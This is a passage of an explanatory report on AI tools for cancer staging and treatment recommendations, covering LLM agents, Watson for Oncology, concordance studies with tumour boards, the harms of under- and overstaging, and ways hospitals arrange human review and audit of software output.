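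AI-PathClinRS also identified about twice as many high-risk patients as the entry criteria for NATALEE, a trial of a CDK4/6 inhibitor. If doctors acted on the score, many more patients might take the drug and risk its side effects. These results do not show that the extra patients would benefit. Testing that would require comparing patients with similar scores who did and did not take the drug.

A clinician can check most of the inputs by confirming that the slide and gene result belong to the right patient, that the tumour's details are correct, and that the nodes are free of cancer. It is much harder to check how the software turns the slide image into a risk score. A radiologist can look again at a node marked on a CT scan, but there is no single place on the slide where a pathologist could confirm the score. A wrong N0 is a particular problem for a score developed on node-negative patients,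 because the software could return a precise-looking number for a patient unlike anyone in the trial data, and the clinician could not tell this from the number.

### Language models that retrieve guidelines and draft a plan

A language model can work from a disorganized patient record and answer in ordinary prose. Developers usually connect it to a collection of guidelines so that it can search for relevant passages before answering. If they also let it run other programs, they call it an agent.

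*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) described an agent built on GPT-4, a model that was two years old when the article appeared. For one simulated patient, the agent used an imaging tool to outline the tumour on scans from two dates and calculated that it had grown by a factor of 3.89. It looked up the patient's mutations in a cancer gene database and ran other models that predict genetic changes from tissue slides. It then searched about 6,800 medical documents and wrote an answer with citations.

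The researchers tested the agent on 20 simulated patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system. Experts had listed 109 points that good answers should contain. The agent covered 87.2% of them, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 without the tools and documents. The four experts judged 223 of the 245 paragraphs in the agent's answers correct, 16 wrong and six harmful. The 91% of "cases" with correct conclusions in the article's abstract is therefore a share of paragraphs, not patients. Each patient's answer had about 12 paragraphs, so one harmful paragraph could spoil an otherwise accurate plan. The citations were less reliable than the advice, as 59 of 257 pointed to material that did not address the statement they were meant to support.

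An agent like this can repeat a staging error just as a rule-based system does. If the record lists N0, the search will tend to find passages about N0 disease. But a language model that reads the whole record might detect a contradiction. In an earlier version of the same work, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agents for Clinical Decision Making in Oncology* (2024), the agent pointed out conflicting information about mutations in two simulated cases and recommended another genetic test. It might also point out a conflict between a recorded N0 and a PET-CT report that describes uptake in a mediastinal node, although neither version tested this.

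HemaGuide, an AI agent for blood cancers, draws on past decisions as well as guidelines. TNM does not apply to most blood cancers, and patients who have already had several treatments may fit no guideline closely. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system converts the written record into a structured summary and then sends the case down one of three routes. The guideline route follows treatment flowcharts, the advanced route searches more than 2,000 past tumour board discussions for similar patients, and the molecular route interprets gene changes. The system then drafts a recommendation with its reasons.

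Past cases can help where guidelines give little direction, but they also reflect the habits of the doctors who decided them. This was one of the main complaints about the best-known treatment recommendation system before language models.

### Watson for Oncology

After a nurse or doctor entered a patient's details, IBM's Watson for Oncology showed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in yellow and treatments it advised against in red. It also supplied relevant guidelines and journal articles.

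The ranking came from doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. A 2017 investigation by the news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, reported that these doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment Watson should rank highest. The system did not learn from patients' survival. It searched the literature for articles to accompany each recommendation, but those articles did not determine which options were marked green. In one training session on bladder cancer, specialists had to assign colours to treatments for which they had almost no evidence. The hospital's lead trainer also said that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week, and that Watson could not change that quickly.

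A year later, STAT obtained slides that an IBM Watson Health executive had presented inside the company in mid-2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) quotes them as describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. According to the slides, the problem was Watson's training, in which one or two doctors per cancer type had worked through invented patients. The number of these patients ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

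Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from a system test and did not concern a real patient. The slides, as STAT reported them, did not mention any harm to patients. The reporting is good evidence that Watson could produce dangerous advice, but not that the advice injured anyone. IBM said it had continually improved the product, with 11 software releases in the previous year.

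Most published research on Watson measured concordance, the share of cases in which it agreed with doctors. Rates ranged from about 33% in an unpublished Danish study to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. According to the internal slides, these studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) used a better method at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They compared Watson's green options with the treatments that clinicians had given to patients with breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer. The clinicians had not seen Watson's advice. The two treatments were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment was Watson's.

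| Panel's judgement of the 147 pairs that differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the clinicians' unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

Simple concordance would have been 53%, which understates Watson's performance because the panel accepted both treatments in more than a third of the pairs that differed. But across those differing pairs, the panel rejected Watson's treatment about half the time and the clinicians' about a third of the time. The gap was widest in lung cancer, where the panel rejected only Watson's treatment in 19 of 88 pairs and only the clinicians' in four. In one of the lung cancer cases, at stage IIB, the panel considered Watson's chemotherapy too toxic for a 75-year-old. Watson did better for a patient with stage IIB breast cancer. It recommended chemotherapy, while the clinicians had given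 only a hormone-blocking drug, which the panel thought was not enough for a tumour that large.

IBM funded the study and employed some of its authors. The researchers also excluded cases in which Watson's options were unavailable in Thailand, and excluding them would have improved Watson's results. But the panel defined an acceptable treatment as one that followed the hospital's own practice, which probably favoured the panel's colleagues. The panel made its judgements in 2019, after some standards had changed, which may explain why it rejected both treatments in 28 pairs. It never reviewed the 166 identical treatments, so the study could not detect mistakes that Watson and the clinicians had both made.

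### Recent comparisons with tumour boards

Researchers now mostly compare language models with tumour boards. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* covers a blinded 2026 study at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India. The hospital's tumour board and ChatGPT, running either GPT-4 or GPT-5, considered the same 106 cases in parallel. Their main answers agreed fully in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. In the cases of partial agreement, assessors preferred ChatGPT's answer in 21 and the board's in 14.

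Agreement depended on the type of decision. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.74 for the aim of treatment, such as cure or symptom relief, 1.68 for radiotherapy, 1.55 for surgery, 1.40 for drug treatment and 1.39 for further tests. This is partly to be expected, since there are only a few possible aims but many drug combinations. For a tool that helps with drug treatment, the drug treatment score is therefore more informative than the overall average of 1.42. The 13 cases of complete disagreement matter most for safety, but an average doesn't show whether ChatGPT's plans for those patients were dangerous, sensible or better than the board's.

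ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) reports a larger test of HemaGuide, with 81.8% concordance in 555 cases at a second hospital. The developers also ran a month-long silent trial, in which the system processed 64 consecutive new cases without influencing care, and concordance was 82.8%. The similar results make it less likely that HemaGuide had simply learned one hospital's preferences.

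The evaluators found invented information in only two of 664 cases, but HemaGuide disagreed with the board in about 100 of the 555 external cases. Almost all of those disagreements must have had other causes, such as a different reading of the evidence or a missed detail about the patient. The low rate of invented facts is reassuring but does not show that the recommendations are safe. DKFZ, the developers' institute, says in *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers* that the developers are preparing a clinical trial to find out whether HemaGuide improves care and long-term outcomes.

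### Why agreement is weak evidence of quality

Measuring concordance means treating the doctors' decision as the right answer, but doctors sometimes change that decision when they learn more. Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making*, compared GPT-4o with clinicians on 844 patients who had had surgery for the type of early breast cancer described above. GPT-4o and the clinicians each decided whether to give chemotherapy before endocrine therapy, first without the Oncotype DX result and then with it.

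Before the result, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians in 68% of the 607 patients treated through a Naples hospital network. The clinicians recommended chemotherapy for 58% of these patients and GPT-4o for 38%. After the result, both recommended it for 24%. GPT-4o's recommendations before and after the result matched in 68% of patients, compared with 56% for the clinicians. So in some of the cases where they initially disagreed, the clinicians later switched to GPT-4o's original recommendation. In the second group of 237 patients, though, GPT-4o was slightly less consistent than the clinicians (60% against 63%), so the Naples figures are not good evidence that it had better judgement.

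Agreement after the test rose to 93% in Naples and 90% in the second group. Much of this agreement probably arose because GPT-4o and the clinicians both relied on the same test score, which strongly influences who has chemotherapy. The agreement is therefore little evidence of how GPT-4o would handle a decision that no single test can settle.

Disagreement is also a poor measure of error when several plans are acceptable. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* (2025), an independent specialist agreed with the tumour board in about 90% of 101 cases, compared with 76% for ChatGPT-4. The realistic target was therefore about 90%, not 100%, and ChatGPT-4 fell well short. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions* (2025) found low agreement between GPT-4o and a board on 102 patients. Yet when two raters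 scored the plans, one scored the board's plan higher in only 36 cases and the other in only 34. Each rated GPT-4o's plan at least as highly in the remaining cases.

A reported concordance rate can also depend a good deal on who does the rating. In *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer* (2025), four oncologists scored how well ChatGPT's plans matched the multidisciplinary team's. Their average scores were very similar, but their agreement on individual patients was modest, with a kappa of 0.31.

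The most serious problem is that concordance gives every disagreement the same weight. Imagine two tools that each agree with a tumour board on 95 of 100 patients with lung cancer, so both have 95% concordance. In the other five cases, the first tool recommends a slightly different but equally suitable chemotherapy. The second puts five patients at risk by recommending surgery alone when they have cancer in the mediastinal nodes.

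In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (2026), two raters scored treatment recommendations for 242 patients with gynaecological cancer without knowing which came from ChatGPT-5 and which from the tumour board. They gave one of the two lowest scores on a five-point scale to 5.0% of ChatGPT-5's recommendations and 1.4% of the board's. ChatGPT-5 performed worse in advanced disease and in decisions about preserving fertility, where a mistake can have serious consequences. It gave fully consistent answers to repeated questions in only 37.2% of cases, so a patient's plan could depend on which answer the clinician saw.

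GPT-4o had a related weakness in the breast cancer study. Among postmenopausal women in Naples, it correctly predicted the Oncotype DX result for 87% of those at low risk but only 43% of those at high risk, who were the most likely to need chemotherapy.

A concordance study can penalise a tool for giving useful advice. Suppose the tumour board overlooks the mediastinal node in the patient with the 2.5 cm tumour and recommends surgery. If a tool detects the node on the scan and recommends a needle sample, the study will count the disagreement as a failure. A Dutch company that was helping IBM to introduce Watson told STAT that it wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking" and was not interested in concordance.

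## What a wrong stage costs the patient

If a cancerous lymph node were missed, the patient with the 2.5 cm lung tumour would lose the chance of drug treatment before surgery. The opposite mistake could do more harm. If someone mistook a healing rib fracture for a metastasis, the patient would be recorded as having stage IV disease, and doctors might offer drugs to control the cancer instead of an operation that could cure it.

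Comparisons of clinical with pathological stages show that both kinds of mistake are common in ordinary practice. Most of the errors described below are therefore human errors rather than AI errors. They show how a wrong clinical stage can harm a patient, but not how often software gets the stage wrong.

### Too little treatment and too much

Understaging often does harm by putting treatments in the wrong order. In stomach cancer, doctors have generally operated first on T1 and T2 tumours with cancer-free lymph nodes, and given chemotherapy before and after surgery for anything more advanced. *High Prevalence of Clinical Understaging in Early Gastric Cancer* (Adams, De La Torre Cisneros and colleagues, 2026) used a large US database to study 4,370 patients who had surgery first because their cancer seemed to be at an early stage. Pathologists found more advanced disease in 1,572 of them (36%).

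These patients had lost the chance of chemotherapy before surgery, and at least 527 of them had none afterwards either. Stomach surgery is hard to recover from, so doctors sometimes delay, reduce or abandon the chemotherapy that should follow it. Adams and colleagues cite the PRODIGY trial, in which 63% of patients who had chemotherapy before and after surgery were alive at eight years, compared with 55% of those who had it only afterwards. If the same difference applied to the understaged patients, chemotherapy before surgery would mean about eight more in every 100 were alive at eight years. That figure probably overstates the loss for many of the 1,572, because PRODIGY enrolled people with advanced tumours and 242 of the understaged patients had a T1 tumour with only one or two cancerous nodes.

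Overstaging exposes patients to treatment they don't need. In *Assessing the role of CT imaging in identifying candidates for neoadjuvant chemotherapy*, Lopes, Soares and colleagues (2026) studied 165 patients at two Portuguese hospitals who had surgery for cancer of the right side of the colon without prior chemotherapy. US guidelines support chemotherapy before surgery if the tumour has grown into neighbouring structures (T4b) or reached the lymph nodes. CT suggested at least one of these features in 98 patients, but pathologists found neither in 37 of them (38%). If doctors had given chemotherapy based on the scans, these 37 would have risked side effects, a delayed operation and a loss of fitness for surgery. The abstract gives the share as 43%, but the counts in the text support 38%.

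The same article reports that CT missed a high-risk feature in eight of the 37 patients rated low-risk on CT (a different group from the other 37). Those 37 and the 98 patients rated high-risk account for 135 of the 165 patients. The remaining 30 had no recorded N category and no sign of T4b on CT, but the article's totals imply that 12 of them did have a high-risk feature. If doctors had treated an unknown N as N0, CT would have missed a high-risk feature in 20 of 67 patients (30%) instead of eight of 37 (22%). Software that records a missing N category as N0 would make the same mistake.

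Overstaging can also lead to needless radiotherapy and larger operations. *Effect of understaging on local recurrence of rectal cancer* (Giesen, Borstlap and colleagues, 2020) lists faecal incontinence, sexual problems and slow wound healing among the harms of a short course of radiotherapy before rectal surgery. In oral cancer, surgeons use the N category to help decide how much tissue to remove from the neck. *Clinical vs. pathological staging in oral squamous cell carcinoma* (Struckmeier, Gosau and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 patients at a German hospital where suspicious nodes led to the larger neck operation. Of the 165 with suspicious nodes, 46 turned out to have no cancer in those nodes.

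Whether a hospital mostly understages or overstages depends partly on how readily its doctors call a node cancerous. The Portuguese scans detected 86% of patients with cancerous nodes but correctly cleared only 46% of those without. *Accuracy of Clinical Staging of Localized Colon Cancer* (Emile, Horesh and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse pattern in a US database, where doctors had detected 51% of patients with cancerous nodes and correctly cleared 97% of the others. Among the roughly 116,600 patients with a usable comparison, the overall stage was too low in 25.9% and too high in 2.6%. The two groups differed in other ways, but a lower threshold for suspicion catches more real spread and raises more false alarms. Developers make the same choice when they set the threshold at which software marks a node.

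### Treatment boundaries

A staging error changes a patient's treatment only if it crosses a treatment boundary, a point at which doctors would choose a different treatment. Adams and colleagues counted only errors of this kind. If a stomach tumour staged as T1 N0 proved to be T2 N0, they did not count it as understaged, because surgery came first for both. Counting every mismatch between the clinical and pathological codes would have given a higher error rate by including many errors that made no difference to treatment.

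The stage boundaries that affect treatment differ between guidelines and move when guidelines change. US guidelines now recommend considering chemotherapy before surgery for T2 N0 stomach cancer as well. Mistaking a T2 tumour for T1 used to be harmless, but the patient can now miss that chemotherapy as a result. Mistaking a T3 tumour for T2 matters less than it did, since the patient may be offered chemotherapy anyway. According to Lopes and colleagues, the European guideline for localised colon cancer makes surgery the standard first treatment. A doctor who followed it would have operated first on the 37 overstaged Portuguese patients, so the CT errors would have done little harm.

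*Artificial intelligence for TNM staging in NSCLC* (Heimer, Dexl and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that marked suspected cancer on PET-CT scans from 306 patients with non-small cell lung cancer. Two specialists staged the cancers from these marks without correcting them. The stage matched the reference standard, an expert reading informed by tumour board decisions, in 207 patients. It was too high in 88 and too low in 11.

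The researchers then drew two boundaries. The lower one, between stages IB and IIA, is roughly where doctors begin to routinely add drug treatment to surgery. The upper one, between IIIC and IVA, is where doctors usually stop aiming for a cure.

| Effect of the error | Stage too high | Stage too low |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed no boundary | 22 | 4 |
| Crossed one boundary | 50 | 6 |
| Crossed both boundaries | 16 | 1 |

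About a quarter of the errors would probably have left treatment unchanged, but 16 patients with early cancer would have appeared to have stage IV disease. The main cause was false metastases. The program marked 196, including 39 areas of wear in bones and joints and 15 rib fractures. Heimer and colleagues expect that a tumour board would normally clear up such findings before treatment, but they did not test this. The study used old scans, and no doctor treated a patient on the basis of the program's marks.

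For the patient with stage IIB lung cancer, missing the node would cross the lower boundary, and mistaking the rib fracture for a metastasis would cross the upper one. Wrongly finding cancer in a second node station on the same side would cross neither. Two boundaries are still a simplification, because stage III includes cancers that surgeons can remove and cancers they can't. Wrongly finding cancer in a node on the opposite side of the chest would raise this patient's recorded stage to IIIB, which also crosses neither boundary but could lead the surgeons not to operate.

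### A harm table for early rectal cancer

The harms of different staging errors are easiest to compare in early rectal cancer, because the possible treatments differ so much. A surgeon can sometimes remove a T1 tumour and leave the rectum in place, which is called local excision. For a deeper tumour, the usual operation is total mesorectal excision, which removes the affected rectum along with the surrounding fat and its lymph nodes. If the nodes look cancerous, doctors may give radiotherapy before surgery.

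*MRI cT1–2 rectal cancer staging accuracy* (Detering, van Oostendorp and colleagues, 2020) compared MRI staging with pathology using a Dutch national audit. About a third of the patients who had the larger operation had a form that leaves a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. The table below uses the paper's counts for 3,025 patients who had the larger operation. The consequences shown are those the assigned stage would normally lead to.

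| True stage, from pathology | MRI stage T1 N0: local excision possible | MRI stage T2 N0: larger operation | MRI stage T1–2 N1: radiotherapy considered, then larger operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T1 N0** (834 patients) | 253: correct | 484: may lose the rectum needlessly | 97: may lose the rectum and have radiotherapy needlessly |
| **T2 N0** (1,678) | 87: local excision may be too little, so a second operation may follow | 1,312: correct | 279: may have radiotherapy needlessly |
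| **T1–2 N1** (513) | 47: local excision leaves cancerous nodes behind | 289: may miss radiotherapy, but the surgeon still removes the nodes | 177: correct |

MRI gave the right stage for 1,742 of the 3,025 patients (58%), too high a stage for 860 and too low a stage for 423. The consequences of these errors vary widely. If a surgeon removes a supposed T1 tumour by local excision and it proves to be T2, the pathologist will see the mistake and the patient can have the larger operation, although it is somewhat riskier as a second procedure. The 47 patients with cancerous nodes are in more danger, because a local excision gives the pathologist no nodes to examine. For the 484 patients in the middle column of the top row, the pathology report shows that the tumour was less advanced than MRI indicated only after the rectum has been irreversibly removed.

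Suppose a tool reads the same scans and corrects 150 of those 484 errors, but also mistakes 150 of the 177 correctly staged N1 cancers for T1 N0. Its accuracy stays at 58%. Yet 150 people have gained a chance to keep their rectum, and another 150 have become candidates for an operation that would leave cancer in their lymph nodes. To judge whether this is a good exchange, we would need to know how many of the second group would relapse or die and how much patients value keeping the rectum, neither of which accuracy measures.

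Adding ultrasound from inside the rectum to MRI seems to reduce overstaging but increase understaging. With MRI alone, doctors overstaged 55% of T1 tumours and understaged 8% of T2 tumours. With both tests, the figures were 31% and 28%. The comparison is rough because only 251 patients had both tests, and their doctors had chosen them for it.

A reviewer never sees the true stage, so they have to read the table down its columns. Of the 387 patients whom MRI staged as T1 N0, 253 (65%) did have T1 N0 disease and 47 (12%) had cancerous nodes. If a reviewer accepted every T1 N0 result, about one in eight of these patients would become a candidate for an operation that leaves cancerous nodes behind.

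The table exaggerates overstaging because it leaves out everyone who had a local excision, and these were often the patients whose T1 tumours the doctors had recognised. Among patients who had the larger operation, MRI overstaged 68% of T1 tumours, compared with 55% once the local excisions are included. But the table also misses some overstaging, because the study enrolled only patients whom doctors had staged as T1 or T2, so a T1 tumour staged as T3 on MRI could not appear. Some of the T1 N0 tumours would have been unsuitable for local excision for other reasons, and the audit does not show how many.

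### Why survival figures are hard to interpret

Comparing survival is one way to estimate the harm from understaging. Adams and colleagues found that 50% of the understaged stomach cancer patients were alive after five years, compared with 77.3% of the others. After adjustment for age, tumour size, grade and other factors, the understaged patients still died at 2.6 times the rate of the others.

Very little of this difference in survival can safely be blamed on the staging error. The understaged patients had more advanced cancer, by definition, and would have done worse even with correct staging. This is confounding, in which a difference in outcome is caused by something associated with the factor under study. Adams and colleagues acknowledge it and describe their survival comparison as an illustration.

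The oral cancer study shows how such comparisons can mislead. Doctors had set the N category too low in 29% of patients and too high in 12%, and both groups had worse overall survival than correctly staged patients. A needlessly large neck operation could do overstaged patients some harm, but the groups also differed from the start. Among correctly staged patients, 88% had no cancer in their nodes, compared with 69% of overstaged patients. The correctly staged group had more patients with a good outlook, partly because N0 is easier to get right. Struckmeier and colleagues adjusted for several risk factors, but this may not have removed the whole difference.

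A fairer test compares understaged patients with others who have the same pathological stage. Giesen and colleagues did this for rectal cancer. Of 1,548 Dutch patients who had surgery in 2011, 233 had a higher N category on pathology than before surgery. These understaged patients did not have a significantly higher risk of the cancer returning in the pelvis, or significantly worse survival, than others with the same pathological N category.

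This is less reassuring than it sounds. For patients with pathological N1 disease, the estimated risk of recurrence in the pelvis was 1.67 times as high after understaging, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 4.12, which is compatible with anything from a modest reduction in risk to a fourfold increase. Dutch guidelines at the time also recommended radiotherapy for almost all tumours beyond T1, and only 131 of the 1,548 patients went straight to surgery. Most understaged patients had some treatment before surgery anyway, so the error often didn't move them across a treatment threshold. The result can't show what understaging would do where the N category decides who has radiotherapy.

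### When treatment removes the evidence

Treatment before surgery also makes pathology less reliable as a reference standard. *Diagnostic Performance and Misclassification Patterns of Preoperative MRI in Rectal Cancer* (Luengo Gómez, Ávila Jiménez and colleagues, 2026) compared MRI with pathology in 152 patients at a Spanish hospital, looking only at whether each tumour was T3 or above. Among the 70 patients who went straight to surgery, the MRI stage was too high in 16 and too low in three. Among the 82 who had chemotherapy, radiotherapy or both first, the stage from the pre-treatment MRI was apparently too high in 45 and too low in none.

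Many of those 45 scans were probably right, and treatment then shrank the tumour before the pathologist saw it. Others were probably wrong from the start, but the pathologist cannot tell from the tissue which ones were.

Overstaging is much easier to overlook than understaging. Suppose a radiologist calls a T2 tumour T3 and the patient has needless radiotherapy. If the pathologist then finds T2, the tumour board may conclude that the radiotherapy shrank the tumour. When a radiologist calls a T3 tumour T2 and the patient goes straight to surgery, the pathologist finds the mistake within days.

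Researchers often deal with the problem by excluding patients treated before surgery, as Emile and colleagues did. The remaining comparisons are sound, but the excluded patients are the ones whose high clinical stage led to extra treatment. The 2.6% rate of overstaging in the US colon data is therefore probably too low. The stomach cancer study can't measure overstaging beyond the treatment boundary, because it included only patients whose clinical stage was below it.

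The lack of a tissue standard also affects software. Earlier treatment may have shrunk many of the tumours in a hospital's pathology records. A model trained to predict the pathological stage from scans taken before that treatment would learn to understage, because its training data would pair scans of large tumours with labels for small ones.

### Stage migration

Even an improvement in staging can make survival figures misleading. Suppose doctors examine the lymph nodes of 100 lung cancer patients on an ordinary scan. A more sensitive scan then finds small deposits of cancer in 20 patients whose nodes had looked clean. Ten of these 20 will be alive in five years, which is worse than average for the group they leave and better than average for the group they join. Moving them therefore raises the survival rate in both groups, even though nobody's treatment has changed.

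| | Alive at five years, ordinary scan | Alive at five years, more sensitive scan |
|---|---|---|
| No cancerous nodes found | 60 of 80 (75%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Cancerous nodes found | 6 of 20 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All patients | 66 of 100 (66%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

Survival has risen in both groups, although no one has lived longer. This is called stage migration, or the Will Rogers phenomenon, after an American comedian who joked that people who moved from Oklahoma to California had raised the average intelligence of both states. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, an article on lymph node examination in lung cancer surgery, warns that stage migration can distort registry studies that compare survival within each pathological stage. Hospitals that examine more nodes will seem to have better results at every stage. Comparing the survival of all patients together, as in the last row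 of the table, guards against this.

A hospital that introduces staging software could easily make this mistake. If the tool marks small nodes that radiologists used to pass over, five-year survival may improve in every stage group, and the hospital may credit the software with saving lives. A new edition of the TNM rules can have a similar effect because it moves patients between stage groups without changing their cancer.

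Stage migration can lead to overtreatment even when the new stage is correct. *Integrating MRI-based tumour staging within the TNM classification system* describes this risk in prostate cancer. Doctors traditionally judged the T category by feeling the prostate with a finger. MRI can show slight growth beyond the prostate that a finger would miss, which moves a patient from T2 to T3a. Doctors then regard him as having locally advanced disease, although he has less cancer than the men they put in that group in the past.

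The evidence for a treatment may then not apply well to him. Giesen and colleagues make a related point about rectal cancer, where most of the large trials of treatment before surgery did not use routine MRI and often selected patients by finger examination. It is uncertain how much those treatments help someone whose spread is visible only on a better scan. A tool that detects ever smaller deposits could add to this uncertainty, even if a pathologist confirmed every deposit.

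### Documented harm from automated staging

A limited search of the medical literature and news coverage found no documented case of an automated cancer stage injuring a patient. The search did not cover recall notices or regulators' incident databases, so such a case may exist. The staging tools in the studies described so far mostly worked on past scans and reports, where their mistakes could not hurt anyone.

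Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes reports of harm involving other kinds of medical AI. After the maker of a navigation system for sinus surgery added AI to it, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Reuters also mentions a heart monitor that allegedly overlooked abnormal rhythms and an ultrasound device that allegedly mislabelled parts of a fetus. Such reports do not establish what caused an injury, and the navigation system's current owner says there is no credible evidence against the system or its AI.

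The official records are also poor. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews the evidence on healthcare AI. The largest set of incident reports it breaks down by outcome has 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm. Nobody knows how many patients the devices were used on, so these reports can't give a rate of harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that 91% of the FDA reports it examined were classed as "malfunction". Only two were classed as deaths. Both involved a blood glucose monitor, and both deaths were reported as unrelated to the device.

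Harmful advice does not always lead to measurable harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model used in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Reviewers judged that it had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to the tool. Many common illnesses improve within 14 days, but that is far too short a period to show the effect of a wrong cancer stage.

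Harm from a wrong stage would be unusually hard to recognise. If software misses a cancerous mediastinal node and the patient has radiotherapy to the tumour alone, doctors will record the cancer's later growth in the node as a relapse. Relapses are common in lung cancer, so nobody has an obvious reason to report an incident. A radiologist would have to reopen the original scan and find the node to discover the error. The hospital could trace the error to the software only if it had also kept the tool's original output.

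## How human review is arranged and when it removes errors

Suppose the staging tool returns N0 for the patient with the 2.5 cm lung tumour, although one mediastinal node contains cancer. Whether a clinician catches the mistake depends partly on what the hospital asks that clinician to do. The hospital may ask the clinician to confirm an N0 already on the screen, or to stage the patient before seeing the software's answer. In some arrangements, no clinician checks the patient's nodes at all.

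### Four ways to arrange the review

The quickest form of review is for a clinician to confirm a prefilled stage. The software enters T1c N0 M0 in the form, and the reviewer accepts or changes it. Accepting takes seconds, but a reviewer who doubts the stage has to reopen the PET-CT and go through the node stations. In the final record, an N0 that a radiologist spent five minutes checking looks the same as one that somebody accepted without checking.

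A hospital can instead ask the clinician to judge first and then look at the tool's answer. For example, a radiologist reads the scan, records N2a, and then sees the software's N0. The disagreement gives the radiologist a reason to look again, and the hospital has two separate answers to compare later with pathology. But the radiologist does as much work as without the tool, and may still drop the correct N2a after seeing the N0. The software also has to enforce the order, since a busy reader who can open the tool's answer first probably will.

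With independent readings, a doctor and the tool each stage the patient without seeing the other's answer, so the tool's answer can't lead the doctor to abandon a correct reading. A third judge decides when they disagree. When they agree, the stage is accepted without further review, which is the method's weakness. The Bangkok study of Watson for Oncology also left agreed cases unreviewed.

Finally, clinicians can review only the cancer stages that the tool flags as least certain. The rest go through without human review.

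Tumour boards in England already have a form of selective review without AI. The *MDT Reform Toolkit* (2023), from Greater Manchester's cancer alliance, GM Cancer, sets out the principle behind NHS England's guidance. Every patient stays on the meeting's list, but the team fully discusses only those who need it, for example because their case is complex. A standard treatment protocol covers the others.

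Sorting patients by complexity can fail badly if the stage is wrong. Our patient has N2 disease and needs several specialists to agree on the order of drugs and surgery. If the node is missed, the patient appears to have a small tumour that has not spread, which is among the most routine forms of lung cancer. The protocol would then lead straight to surgery, without the discussion that might have exposed the error. Somebody therefore needs to confirm the stage before a case is treated as routine.

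Software can also decide which patients get human review. *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system* describes a UK breast cancer study in which two-person teams made treatment decisions with and without a decision support tool. The researchers also trained a model to choose whether each patient should go to the tool or to the full meeting. A hospital that used such a model would need to check how it sorts patients as well as the treatment advice.

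Selective review is still uncommon in the UK. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026), a survey of 1,455 cancer staff, only 46% of those who answered the question had heard of NHS England's 2020 guidance. Of those who had, 13% said their meetings had fully adopted it. That may change. Healthcare Management's *Reform of MDT team working needed to meet National Cancer Plan targets* reports that the King's Fund, a health think tank, has recommended that teams discuss only complex or uncertain cases while keeping oversight of the routine ones, and that the college has committed to new guidance in spring 2027.

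### Later audit

A hospital can also check stages weeks or months afterwards. The standards in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Multidisciplinary team meetings* require radiologists to record major discrepancies between their opinion and the surgical or pathology report, and to present them at local learning meetings. A hospital could extend this to software by recording the tool's original stage, the reviewer's final stage and the pathological stage for each patient.

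| Tool | Reviewer | Pathologist | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| N0 | N2a | N2a | The reviewer corrected the tool |
| N0 | N0 | N2a | The reviewer let the error through |
| N2a | N0 | N2a | The reviewer wrongly overrode the tool |

Audit comes too late to change the first treatment of a patient whose node everyone missed. It can help later patients by showing that the tool misses nodes in a certain station, or that reviewers accept the tool's N0 results too readily. The hospital can then change the tool, the way review is arranged, or both.

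Pathology alone can't support such an audit, because it is missing for patients who had no surgery and unreliable for those who had drug treatment before surgery. A hospital would also need radiologists to re-read a random sample of scans, including some where the tool and the reviewer agreed. This work would require staff time. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Multisociety proposals for reforming patient pathways and decision making*, several professional bodies argue that cancer teams should focus on audit, quality improvement and research.

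### TrustedMDT in Oxford

TrustedMDT, the Oxford system, runs inside Microsoft Teams and is one of the few staging tools built from the start for tumour boards. Each of its three main components directs a group of smaller ones with their own data and tools. According to the University of Oxford, the system has to reason through the guidelines and check its work against the patient's history. Clinicians can add information during the meeting and question the reasons for a recommendation, and they make the final decision.

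This arrangement looks closest to confirming a prefilled stage, since the board starts with a stage and a draft plan. It would be closer to judging first if the radiologist had read the scan and recorded N2a before seeing either, but the university's announcement doesn't specify the order.

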